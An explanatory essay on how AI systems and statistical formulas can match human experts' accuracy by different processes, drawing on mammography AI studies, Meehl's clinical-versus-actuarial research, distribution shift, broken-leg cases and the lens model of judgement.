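# When an AI System Matches Experts by a Different Process: What Happens on Unfamiliar Cases

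## What does it mean to match an expert by a different process?

A computer system can match a human expert at a task of judgement, such as reading an X-ray or predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, without doing the task the way the expert does. Researchers usually establish the match by giving the system and experts the same cases, comparing their answers with what turned out to be true, and finding that both got about the same share right. Psychologists ran such tests on simple formulas decades before anyone ran them on modern AI. Both sets of tests have the same practical problem, which is that the score describes only the cases tested, and later cases may be different.

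Breast screening provides a well-documented example of an AI system matching experts. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) compared a commercial AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 mammograms (X-ray exams of the breast) from southern Denmark. The radiologists flagged 63.5% of the cancers (their sensitivity) and passed 97.7% of the cancer-free exams as normal (their specificity). The AI system's figures were 62.6% and 97.7%. The specificities match because the researchers chose the system's cut-off to reproduce the radiologists' specificity on these exams. At that cut-off, the sensitivities were also about equal.

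But the radiologists and the AI disagreed on 23% of the 2,033 cancers in the sample. The radiologists flagged 1,291 and the AI flagged 1,273, so roughly 240 cancers were flagged only by the radiologists and roughly 225 only by the AI. The AI caught fewer tumours up to 10 mm across than the radiologists did (347 against 394), but more between 21 and 50 mm (211 against 174). *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* reports the same pattern in a much smaller sample of 26 cancers. The cancers AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those human readers missed.

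Even the equal accuracy depends on how one counts cancers. A woman whom the Danish radiologists recalled went on to further tests, which could find her tumour. A woman whom only the AI flagged got no such tests, because the AI read the films after the fact, so her tumour counted only if it surfaced within 24 months. That tilts the comparison towards the radiologists. When Kühl and colleagues added the cancers that doctors found at the next screening or up to seven years later, the AI came out ahead, at 35.1% against 31.5%. (Both figures are low, presumably because many of those tumours were invisible or absent at the time of the exam.)

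### Equal accuracy and equal answers

Someone who calls this system "as good as a radiologist" could mean that it is right as often, that it gives the same answer on each case, or that it reaches its answers by the same process. *Process* here means the steps and cues that lead from the information to the answer. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

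Two judges can be equally accurate and still give different answers. If each answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 85 right, each makes 15 mistakes. If they make the same 15 mistakes, they agree on every question. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 30 questions, and exactly one of them is wrong on each. So two judges who both score 85% can disagree on anywhere from zero to 30% of the questions.

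*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the expected agreement between two judges with accuracies p and q whose errors are independent. It is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong. For two judges at 85%, this is 0.7225 + 0.0225, or 74.5%, so they would disagree on about a quarter of the questions, near the top of the possible range of 0% to 30%.

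By the same formula, unrelated errors in the Danish study, where the sensitivities were 63.5% and 62.6%, would have produced disagreement on about 47% of the cancers. Kühl and colleagues observed half that, 23%, so the AI and the radiologists missed many of the same cancers. Some of this overlap may come from the images rather than the readers. In a large New York collection of mammograms, about a third of the exams that led to a biopsy showed no visible lesion even when radiologists looked again knowing the result, and any reader, human or machine, will tend to miss those. Two radiologists also disagree with each other, so 23% disagreement does not by itself show that the AI reads mammograms in an unusual way.

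When people and an AI system are about equally accurate, their disagreements can be useful. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people got 62.5% of the items in an AI-safety evaluation right and an AI model got 65.3%, but they got different items right. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would have scored more than ten points above either. Nobody can choose that reliably, and the paper reports that automatic methods of choosing between the answers added little.

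### Equal answers and equal process

An AI system could agree with an expert on every case and still use a different process. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two standard procedures for putting a list in order, which always produce the same list by different steps. It is easier to find evidence that two processes differ. Geirhos and colleagues argue that if two judges' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, the judges are not using the same strategy.

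An AI system can reach the right answer by a faulty process. In one multiple-choice case from *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult real patient cases, all seven AI systems chose the correct option, but three had misread the image. Grading only the chosen options would have missed those three errors.

To learn about process, researchers have to alter the cues and see whose answers change. Two studies from New York University show how this differs from measuring accuracy. In *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, Wu, Phang and colleagues (2019) gave 720 mammogram exams to 14 readers and to a neural network, a program that learns its own cues from examples. The network was as accurate as experienced radiologists. Averaging its estimate with a radiologist's was more accurate than either alone, which suggests that their errors differed.

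In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) then blurred the same 720 exams to varying degrees, which removes fine detail. For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring had almost no effect on ten radiologists but made the networks worse at telling malignant cases from the rest. Much of the detail the networks depended on lay outside the regions that radiologists had marked as most suspicious, so the networks were using something the radiologists ignored. Networks trained on blurred images separated the cases about as well, so they did not need that detail. For microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits, blurring hurt both groups, so the experiment could not show whether their processes differed. The soft-tissue result rests on only 30 malignant lesions, but it held for two different network designs.

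### Clinical judgement and actuarial prediction

The standard terms for the two kinds of judge come from psychology. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl define *clinical judgement* as judgement in which an expert combines the information in his or her head. In *actuarial prediction*, or statistical prediction, no human judge does the combining, and the conclusion rests solely on empirically established relations between the data and the outcome. Clinical judgement includes decisions outside medicine, such as when a parole board discusses a case and votes.

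Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, make nearly the same distinction but use a broader category, "mechanical" prediction. It covers any scheme whose output anyone can reproduce exactly, whether or not the scheme came from statistics. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of a tax credit with an income threshold. The rule is mechanical, but it is not actuarial because nobody derived it from the rates of past events. All these definitions concern how information is combined, and the information can be of any kind. For example, a nurse's impression of a patient can go into a formula once someone has recorded it as a rating.

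Recht places today's AI on the actuarial side, as the latest name for rules that turn past rates into predictions. That seems right for a system like the New York network, which learned from biopsy results and whose rule stayed fixed once training ended. The big difference from the older formulas is that nobody wrote down its cues. A reader can inspect a formula that adds up a dozen items on a sheet of paper, but the New York network has 6,132,592 adjustable numbers, and it took an experiment with blurred images to find out even roughly what some of them respond to.

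"A fixed rule learned from data, with unstated cues" accurately describes most of the systems that researchers have compared with experts, but it describes general-purpose AI models only approximately. These models learn largely from text that people wrote, including experts' opinions, and only partly from records of what happened to particular patients or prisoners. Their output may also vary. In *ClinEdge*, the same system sometimes gave different answers to the same case on different dates, which fails Grove and Meehl's test of exact reproducibility.

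### The ways in which cases change

A rule learned from data works on new cases to the extent that they resemble the old ones. *Distribution shift* is the general term for any difference between the cases used to build or test a system and the cases it is now used on. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, note that different fields also use the terms data set shift, domain shift and data shift, with slightly different meanings. They classify the main kinds by which part of the data's distribution changes. In the table, X stands for the information used to make the prediction, Y for the outcome, and P(Y given X) for the probability of the outcome among cases with that information.

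| What changes | Example | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | A model that learned from younger patients meets older ones | P(X) moves, P(Y given X) stays |
| The base rate, meaning how common the outcome is | A disease with the same symptoms is more common at a second hospital | P(Y) moves, P(X given Y) stays |
| The relation between cue and outcome | A new treatment protocol changes how patients with the same features fare | P(Y given X) moves, P(X) stays |
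| The measuring device | A different scanner gives a different picture of the same disease | P(X given Y) moves, P(Y) stays |
| The facts on record | COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, and earlier cases went down as pneumonia or respiratory distress | X or Y gains a value that no past case had |

Butler and colleagues write that in healthcare, several kinds of change usually occur together. It still matters which kinds are present, because the remedies differ. They imagine a hospital that adopts another hospital's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and finds that it no longer works. Analysts assume that the mix of patients has changed and reweight the data, but this helps little. The model fails because the two hospitals use different monitors, and calibrating the measurements would have fixed it.

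A shift can also make a system's answers less useful without breaking its match with the expert. In Denmark, about 18 of every 100 exams that the AI flagged were cancer cases. In a population with half as many cancers, that would fall to about 10 in 100, even if the AI's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The radiologists' figure would fall in almost exactly the same way. The match fails only if the change affects something that one process relies on and the other does not.

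### The broken leg

Meehl's best-known example comes from his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on any given Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who sees the cast will lower the estimate to nearly zero, while the table will still give 90%.

A *broken-leg case* is one with a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not take into account. Unlike the shifts in the table, it involves no change in Fridays in general, and the formula will work as well as before once the leg heals. More data of the same sort can't easily fix the problem, because broken legs are so rare that years of Fridays might contain none, and adding a column for them would still miss other rare events, such as jury duty or a death in the family. The Danish AI had neither clinical data nor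 earlier mammograms, so a case with a decisive fact that appeared only there would have been a broken-leg case for it.

The example shows that an expert can know something that a formula leaves out, but not that experts are good at telling such facts from ones that only seem special. Meehl insisted on testing this by recording how often clinicians are right when they say that a case is different.

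### Unfamiliar to whom?

The cast is new to the table, though people see casts every day. Whether a case is unfamiliar depends on who or what is judging it, since each judge has learned from different cases. Makino's blurred mammograms are a measured example. A blurred soft-tissue mass was in effect an ordinary case for the radiologists but an unfamiliar one for networks trained only on sharp images.

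A rare form of tumour could also easily be new to a radiologist with less than five years' experience but well represented in a model's training data. The New York collection contains 985 breasts with biopsy-confirmed cancer. At the Danish rate of about eight cancers per thousand exams, a radiologist would have to read some 120,000 exams to see as many. Radiologists with less than five years' experience did more than half of the first readings in Denmark.

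In principle, one can check a new case against a model's training data. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that people have no finite, controlled training set, only a lifetime of varied experience. They instead measure how much a given distortion of an image lowers people's accuracy, and treat that as the distance from the familiar. This makes comparisons possible, but an image can be difficult without being unfamiliar, as a badly smeared photograph is for someone who looks at smeared photographs all day.

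Some cases are new to everyone. Recht observes that if the outcomes of new cases are completely unlike past experience, the clinician and the actuary are both stuck. The two may still match each other, but with much lower accuracy.

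## What did seventy years of comparing experts with formulas find?

Simple formulas have usually predicted human behaviour and illness at least as well as experts with the same information. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, concluded this in 1954 after reviewing 16 to 20 studies. Extracts from his book in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* report that the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians, or more accurate, in all but one of them. Well over a hundred later comparisons have mostly had the same result. But nearly all of them score each judge by an average over a batch of cases, which can hide how the judge does on the few unusual ones.

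### What counts as a fair comparison

Meehl wanted the expert and the formula to work from the same data. He also wanted researchers to test the formula on fresh cases, because an equation with adjustable weights will partly fit chance patterns in the sample it was built on. One index in his book had a correlation of 0.62 with clients' rated progress in the original sample, but only 0.52 among 47 new cases. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) In a 1989 article, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl added that the fresh cases should represent the setting where people will use the rule.

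Few studies meet all three conditions. In one that does, loan officers used the accounts of 60 firms to predict which would go bankrupt within three years. Half of the firms did. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and a formula classified 82% correctly. A much smaller share of a bank's ordinary borrowers go bankrupt, so neither figure is a good guide to accuracy in everyday lending.

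Researchers have broken the same-information rule most often, nearly always by giving the expert more information. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) points out that an expert's win may then be due entirely to the extra information, whereas the conclusion is clear if the formula wins with less. For instance, an intensive-care specialist predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than doctors' judgement.

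### Parolees, students and biopsies

The earliest known comparison, by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, dates from 1928. He studied 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 facts about each man, such as his age, offence and previous record, were favourable. The count predicted reoffending very well at the extremes. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

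Meehl reports that two prison psychiatrists were right in 85% and 80% of their predictions of success, against 76% for the count, and in 30% and 51% of their predictions of failure, against 69% for the count. Recht gives the same figures for the psychiatrists but 86% for success and 51% for failure for the count, perhaps because he uses a different cut-off. Both sets of figures overstate the psychiatrists' accuracy relative to the count, because the psychiatrists could call a man doubtful and make no prediction, while the count covered everyone. Burgess did not test the count on a fresh sample, but Grove and Meehl argue that this hardly matters, since he gave every fact the same weight and so had no weights to overfit.

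Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 new students at Minnesota gave the experts a much bigger advantage in information. A clerk entered each student's school rank and a test score into an equation. Counsellors had both numbers plus an interview, a personality inventory, further test results and an eight-page form. The two methods predicted women's first-term grades about equally well, with correlations of 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the equation. For men, the correlations were 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the equation.

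Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, shows more clearly where experts go wrong. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features they considered relevant, then gave each patient an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings modestly predicted survival. So the pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but lost it when they combined their observations into one judgement.

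A formula can beat experts and still predict poorly. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, parole interviewers rated prisoners' prospects, and none of their ratings correlated above 0.06 with any outcome over the next year. A formula based on offence type, past convictions and breaches of prison rules reached only 0.22. Dawes and colleagues suggest that much of what decides such cases happens after the prediction, such as which old friends a parolee runs into during his first days out.

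### The Goldberg Rule

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg's 1965 study is the most useful of the early ones for the question of unfamiliar cases, because he tried a formula in several places. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe it in their 1989 article. The task was to use a patient's answers to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire, to tell whether the patient was psychotic (roughly, out of touch with reality) or neurotic. The questionnaire gives scores on a set of scales. Goldberg compared these scores with patients' diagnoses and arrived at a short rule: add the scores on three scales, subtract the scores on two others, and call the patient psychotic if the result is 45 or more.

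He then collected 861 new profiles from seven settings and had 29 judges, both novices and experts, classify them. The judges averaged 62% correct, and the rule got 70%. The rule matched the judges in three settings and did better in the other four.

This is decent evidence that a formula can still work in a new setting. But the change in setting was fairly small, since the mix of patients could differ but the questionnaire and the two diagnoses stayed the same. The judges also saw only the profiles, so they couldn't use any local knowledge that a clinician might have about his or her own patients. And the "correct" answers were diagnoses that other clinicians had made, so the rule was partly predicting how clinicians tend to label patients.

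### Counting the studies

Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), gathered the studies of health and human behaviour that measured the accuracy of both clinicians and formulas. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. In Grove and Meehl's summary of the same project, 64 of the 136 studies clearly favoured the formula, 8 clearly favoured the clinicians and 64 came out about equal. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common, and neither the clinicians' training nor their experience made much difference.

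Six years later, Ægisdóttir and colleagues put the formulas' advantage at 13% in their most rigorous set of studies. According to Recht, statistical methods did better on 52% of the 48 predictions in that set, clinicians did better on 10%, and the two performed similarly on 38%.

The pattern extends to hiring and admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. Formulas' predictions of job performance had an average correlation of 0.44 with supervisors' ratings and other performance measures, compared with 0.28 for experts' predictions, even though many of the experts knew the organisation and had extra information about the candidates. For students' grades, the correlations were 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for experts. For other academic outcomes, such as finishing a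 degree, they were nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46.

All these reviews inherit the weaknesses of the studies they count. In a 2021 survey of reviews on predicting reoffending, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier and that 89% had serious flaws. Many used a legal or administrative decision as a stand-in for an expert's prediction. The team's stricter review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), included only direct comparisons, from 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of risk. Risk assessment tools still predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement did, even after the researchers allowed for bias in the studies.

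The evidence in medicine is less one-sided. Published comparisons of doctors' prognoses with formulas are split fairly evenly, though most have a high risk of bias. For diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mainly to different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A doctor who sends more people for tests will miss fewer diseases but raise more false alarms. Which method is better then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a count of wins doesn't measure.

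### Why formulas do so well

A formula always gives the same answer for the same data, but experts often don't, because they get tired, are influenced by a striking case they have just seen, or weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next. Kuncel and colleagues give the example of an assessor who counts past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for another. This would be a strength if it reflected real insight into the candidates.

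Psychologists have checked whether it does, using a method called the lens model. It splits an expert's judgements into a part that a weighted sum of the cues can reproduce, a random part, and a consistent remainder that might be intuition. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted-sum part has any relation to what actually happens. (This is also why an equation that imitates an expert can be more accurate than the expert.)

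Experts also give cues the wrong weights. A statistical formula weights each cue by how well it has predicted the outcome in the past, so a vivid but useless fact gets almost no weight. Among the Pennsylvania parolees who were convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of "assaultive potential" had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, compared with 0.45 for a yes-or-no measure of past heroin use.

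Dawes, Faust and Meehl add in the 1989 article that experts rarely get the feedback they need to correct their weights. A parole board never learns how the prisoners it kept inside would have behaved, and a psychologist may never hear what became of a patient. However, feedback alone doesn't seem to be enough. Some judges practised on thousands of the questionnaire profiles and were given the correct diagnosis each time, but none reached the Goldberg Rule's 70%.

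None of these explanations requires the formula to contain deep knowledge of its subject. Burgess's count, for example, wasn't based on a theory of crime. Its advantage came from consistently applying relations that held among Illinois parolees in the 1920s, and it may lose that advantage where those relations don't hold.

### Moving a formula to a new place

Dawes, Faust and Meehl took this worry seriously. They wrote in 1989 that much of the research had used restricted samples, that the best weights for one population may not be the best for another, and that nobody should apply a rule "mindlessly" in a new setting.

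Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022), in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, applied a standard formula for predicting violence to people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. The formula still ranked people well by their likelihood of reoffending, but it substantially overestimated how many would be violent. It would therefore have worked reasonably well for deciding whom to supervise most closely, but using it to detain everyone above a stated level of risk would have led to too many people being detained.

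Grove and Meehl nevertheless think clinicians make too much of this problem. Suppose a formula has been 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies. Even if it loses half that advantage in a new clinic, it is still more accurate, unless the local clinicians are much better than the ones in the studies. The clinicians may also have come from elsewhere, bringing habits they learned on other patients. A clinic that is still worried can have a clerk count the formula's correct and incorrect predictions over a few hundred cases.

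They also argue mathematically that the exact weights in a formula usually matter little. If all the cues point in the right direction, weighting them equally, as Burgess did, predicts nearly as well as using the best weights. Kuncel and colleagues use the same argument against the idea that experts adapt better when a job changes. A formula would keep most of its accuracy unless some cue switched from a good sign to a bad one, and they say no one has ever observed such a switch. They also say the literature contains no evidence that experts adapt better.

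For a short list of sensible cues, such as grades and test scores, I would expect this argument to hold.

It is much weaker for a system like the New York mammogram network, because nobody listed its cues, so nobody can check in advance that each will keep predicting in the same direction. "No one has observed it" is also weak evidence when few studies have examined a formula before and after a large change.

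### Does scoring by averages decide the contest?

Recht argues that the formulas' success follows almost automatically from how researchers score forecasts. Each case has recorded data x and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A judge gives each case a forecast p. Researchers grade each forecast with a scoring rule S(p, y), and the judge's result is the average grade over all cases. Cases with identical data must get identical forecasts.

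Now sort the cases into groups with identical data. If the event happened in a share q of some group, the average grade in that group is

q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0).

The overall result is the average of these group grades, weighted by the size of each group. So the best forecast for a group depends only on q and the scoring rule. The Brier score, for example, is (p − y)², where lower is better. The group's average is then q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. The best forecast is therefore the group's own rate, which is what an actuarial table is meant to supply. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of metric fixes the best way to predict.

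The derivation is correct, but it describes the best possible rule, which one could work out only after seeing the outcomes. It doesn't imply that a crude count like Burgess's will beat psychiatrists, who could in principle have learned the same rates from experience. It took studies comparing the two to show that real formulas often did better than real experts.

A real table also has to use old rates. Suppose the rate in some group was 90% when someone compiled the table and has since fallen to 50%. Forecasting 90% now adds (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16, to the table's average squared error in that group, and any expert whose forecast lies between 10% and 90% will score better. Recht says that his argument depends on the future resembling the past. It therefore explains why formulas win on familiar cases but gives no reason to expect them to win on unfamiliar ones.

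Meehl wanted a tally of the exceptions experts claim, so even an exception like Professor Glotz's broken leg would be scored the same way. He wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word". The Brier score shows how the tally would work. If an expert forecasts 0% instead of the table's 90%, the score improves by 0.81 if Glotz stays at home and worsens by 0.99 if he goes out. Such exceptions improve the average score only if the expert is right more than 55% of the time.

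Recht accepts that this is how to maximise an average. He objects that a doctor or a judge may consider benefits that no score measures, and that the person concerned cares more about their own case than about the average.

### Exceptions and rare cases

In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl listed three circumstances in which an expert might still improve on a formula. In one of them, the expert can reason from a well-supported theory, which can predict an outcome that has never occurred before and so has no past rate. They thought this might explain the few medical studies in which doctors had a slight advantage. In another, the outcome depends on complicated patterns among the cues. The older evidence for this one is poor. When Grove and Meehl excluded one very large study, formulas that allowed for such patterns beat clinicians by only about two percentage points more than simpler formulas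 did.

The remaining circumstance is that the formula leaves out a rare fact, such as the broken leg, or a special cost or benefit. Grove and Meehl concede that rare facts can matter a great deal in total, because there may be many kinds, each seldom seen. But they doubt that clinicians are good at spotting them. When a clinician and a formula agree, they are right equally often, so if clinicians were usually right when they disagreed, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and in the studies they aren't.

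As Grove and Meehl themselves point out, that reasoning has a gap. Many disagreements with the formula come from an expert's inconsistency and poor weighting of the evidence rather than from any special fact. Imagine 1,000 yes-or-no cases in which the expert and the formula disagree on 200. In 180 of those, the expert is being inconsistent, and is right in 72. In the other 20, the expert has noticed something like a broken leg, and is right in 18. The formula is right in the remaining 110 disagreements, so it is more accurate overall, but forbidding the expert to override it in those 20 cases would make the results worse.

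The published averages can't rule out that formulas fail on a small group of cases that experts get right. Across the 136 studies, Grove and Meehl counted a result as a tie unless the gap was at least about ten percentage points. A formula could therefore get every case wrong in a group that made up 3% of the total, while experts got them all right, and the study could still count as a tie or even a win for the formula.

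Dawes ran an informal test of exceptions while helping to select graduate students at the University of Oregon. The department had decided to automatically reject applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. Without telling his colleagues, Dawes passed along any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a special strength. None was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission, because there was always someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength. This suggests that many apparent exceptions are less unusual than they seem. But the test measured only the committee's opinion of these applicants, and nobody found out how they would have done as students.

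For ordinary cases, there is good reason to trust a tested formula over unaided judgement in most of the fields studied, though the evidence is least settled in medicine. For rare cases, the most important study would separate an expert's deliberate, clear-cut exceptions from their other disagreements with the formula and score those exceptions on their own. Grove and Meehl wrote in 1996 that they knew of no such study.

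## Why does reproducing an expert's answers not show the expert's reasoning?

Burgess's and Goldberg's formulas predicted facts about people, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. From the 1950s, psychologists also built formulas that predict an expert's answers. To make one, a researcher describes a batch of cases by the same few numbers, has an expert rate each case, and finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings, without using the actual outcomes. Many of these formulas reproduce the ratings well, but that doesn't show that the expert does the same calculation mentally.

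### Calcite and aragonite

A formula can reproduce an expert's answers without following the expert's reasoning. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) explains this with an analogy from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so a chemist who tests only their composition will find no difference. A mineralogist who tests their optical properties will find one, because the crystals have different structures. When aragonite turns into calcite, mineralogists call the result a *paramorph* of aragonite. Hoffman thought that a formula for a judge's ratings was, like the chemist's description, accurate and useful but incomplete. A *paramorphic model* is therefore one that reproduces a judge's answers but may not reproduce the judge's process.

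Hoffman's main formulas were weighted sums, which multiply each cue by a weight and add the results. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues about each person. The best weighted sum had a correlation of 0.948 with one judge's ratings and 0.829 with the other's. When the judges rated the same people again some days later, their new ratings had correlations of 0.876 and 0.836 with their old ones. So the formula matched the first judge's original ratings more closely than that judge's own second ratings did.

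Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues to show how much each one mattered to them. The judge whom the formula predicted less well gave points that agreed closely with the formula's weights, while the judge it predicted almost perfectly gave points that agreed less closely. The second judge may have had a poor idea of his or her own method, or the formula may have reached the same ratings by a different process. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is correct.

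A counselling psychologist, whom Hoffman calls Psychologist D, rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said he looked for an overall pattern in which, for example, the scores for "change" and "affiliation" affected his rating only if both were quite high or quite low. Hoffman turned this account into a formula that multiplied paired scores together and emphasised extreme ones. Its correlation with D's ratings was 0.88, whereas a plain weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

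By Hoffman's own argument, however, the result doesn't show that D was adding up scores. The complex formula was only one possible translation of what D had said, and a weighted sum can closely imitate a process that doesn't use one. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example. Experimenters assigned each ellipse in a set the value ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, eccentricity and greyness. The best weighted sum of the three correlated 0.97 with those values. Someone who saw only the ellipses and their values could easily have concluded that the experimenters were just adding up the three measurements, not multiplying them in pairs first.

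The imitation works because raising any of the three numbers raises the value, and a straight line stays close to the curve over a limited range. Suppose each number ranges from 1 to 6. The best weighted sum is then 7(i + j + k) − 36.75. When all three numbers are 3, the true value is 27 and the sum gives 26.25. But when all three are 12, the true value is 432 and the sum gives about 215.

### Two formulas for the same answers

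Hoffman gives a simpler example of two formulas that nobody could tell apart. Suppose that a judge's ratings depend on two cues, X and Y, and that this formula predicts them with 95% accuracy:

J = X + Y

Then, Hoffman says, so does this one, in which the root is the positive one:

J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so taking the root gives X + Y. We have no more reason to say that the judge "uses" the first formula than the second.

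Hoffman doesn't mention that the two formulas agree only when X + Y is not negative. For X = 1 and Y = 2, both give 3. For X = −3 and Y = 1, the plain sum gives −2 but the positive root gives 2. Negative values are common in this kind of work, because researchers often express a score as its distance above or below the average.

Imagine a judge who has rated only people with above-average scores on both cues. A researcher couldn't tell from any number of these ratings which of two formulas fits the judge. A rating of someone with two very low scores would show which one fits, because one formula gives a very low rating and the other a very high one. Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem underspecification, in which many different models score equally on the test data. Quicksort and Mergesort will always put a list in the same order, but other pairs of processes that have matched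 so far can give different answers on new cases.

This didn't worry Hoffman, who thought that a model need not resemble the judge's actual thought process. That is reasonable for predicting more ratings of the same sort, but much less so for finding out what the judge would do with a new sort of case.

Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist who pioneered this research, and his colleagues were less careful than Hoffman. Hammond had fitted weighted sums to clinicians' estimates of the IQs of 39 patients. The sums' predictions for another 39 patients had a median correlation of 0.85 with the clinicians' estimates. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, report that by 1964 Hammond and his colleagues were calling clinicians' inferences "nearly identical" to multiple regression, the statistical method that finds the weights. In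 1996 Hammond listed his emphasis on regression among his own mistakes. Other researchers have since reproduced people's judgements with very different rules, including some that can decide a case on a single cue.

### Models that beat the judges they copy

A model fitted to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed this with the 861 questionnaire profiles and 29 judges from his earlier study. For each judge, he fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scale scores to the judge's own ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then checked the judges and their models against the diagnoses. The model was more accurate than the judge for 25 of the 29 judges, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the judges. Even when Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest,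 they were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

Later reviews found the same pattern in many other tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) averaged results from 259 task settings and found correlations of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of those judges. Replacing judges with models of themselves is called bootstrapping. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) examined 52 tasks chosen to resemble real decisions and found that the models were more accurate in 42. The average gain was 0.07.

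Dawes knew of one published exception, a study of loan officers predicting bankruptcy, in which 77% of the officers did better than their models. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models did better than the officers. The officers' answers were the same in both analyses, so the result depended on how the modeller had coded the cues.

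### The lens model equation

The *lens model equation* shows how a copy can beat the original. It uses two weighted sums of the same cues, one fitted to the outcomes and one fitted to the judge's ratings:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the ratings and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum fitted to them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from a weighted sum of these cues.
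- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum fitted to them.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge's weights work about as well as the best ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained in the outcomes and in the ratings. If C is positive, the judge has some valid knowledge that a weighted sum of these cues can't express, such as a pattern among the cues or a fact that isn't on the list.

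Replacing the judge with the model sets Rs to 1, because a weighted sum predicts the model perfectly. The second half of the equation then becomes zero, so the model's accuracy is G·Re.

For a judge with G = 0.9, Re = Rs = 0.7 and C = 0.3, the first term of the equation is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441 and the second is 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153, so the judge's accuracy is 0.594. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The model is more accurate even though it leaves out the knowledge reflected in C, which supplied about a quarter of the judge's accuracy. If C were above about 0.37, the judge would be more accurate.

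Goldberg's averages show the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. For his typical judge, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term of the equation comes to about 0.24 and the second to about 0.05. Replacing the judge with the model raises the first term by about 0.07 and removes the second, for a small net gain. So roughly a sixth of the typical judge's accuracy came from the second term, which the model omits.

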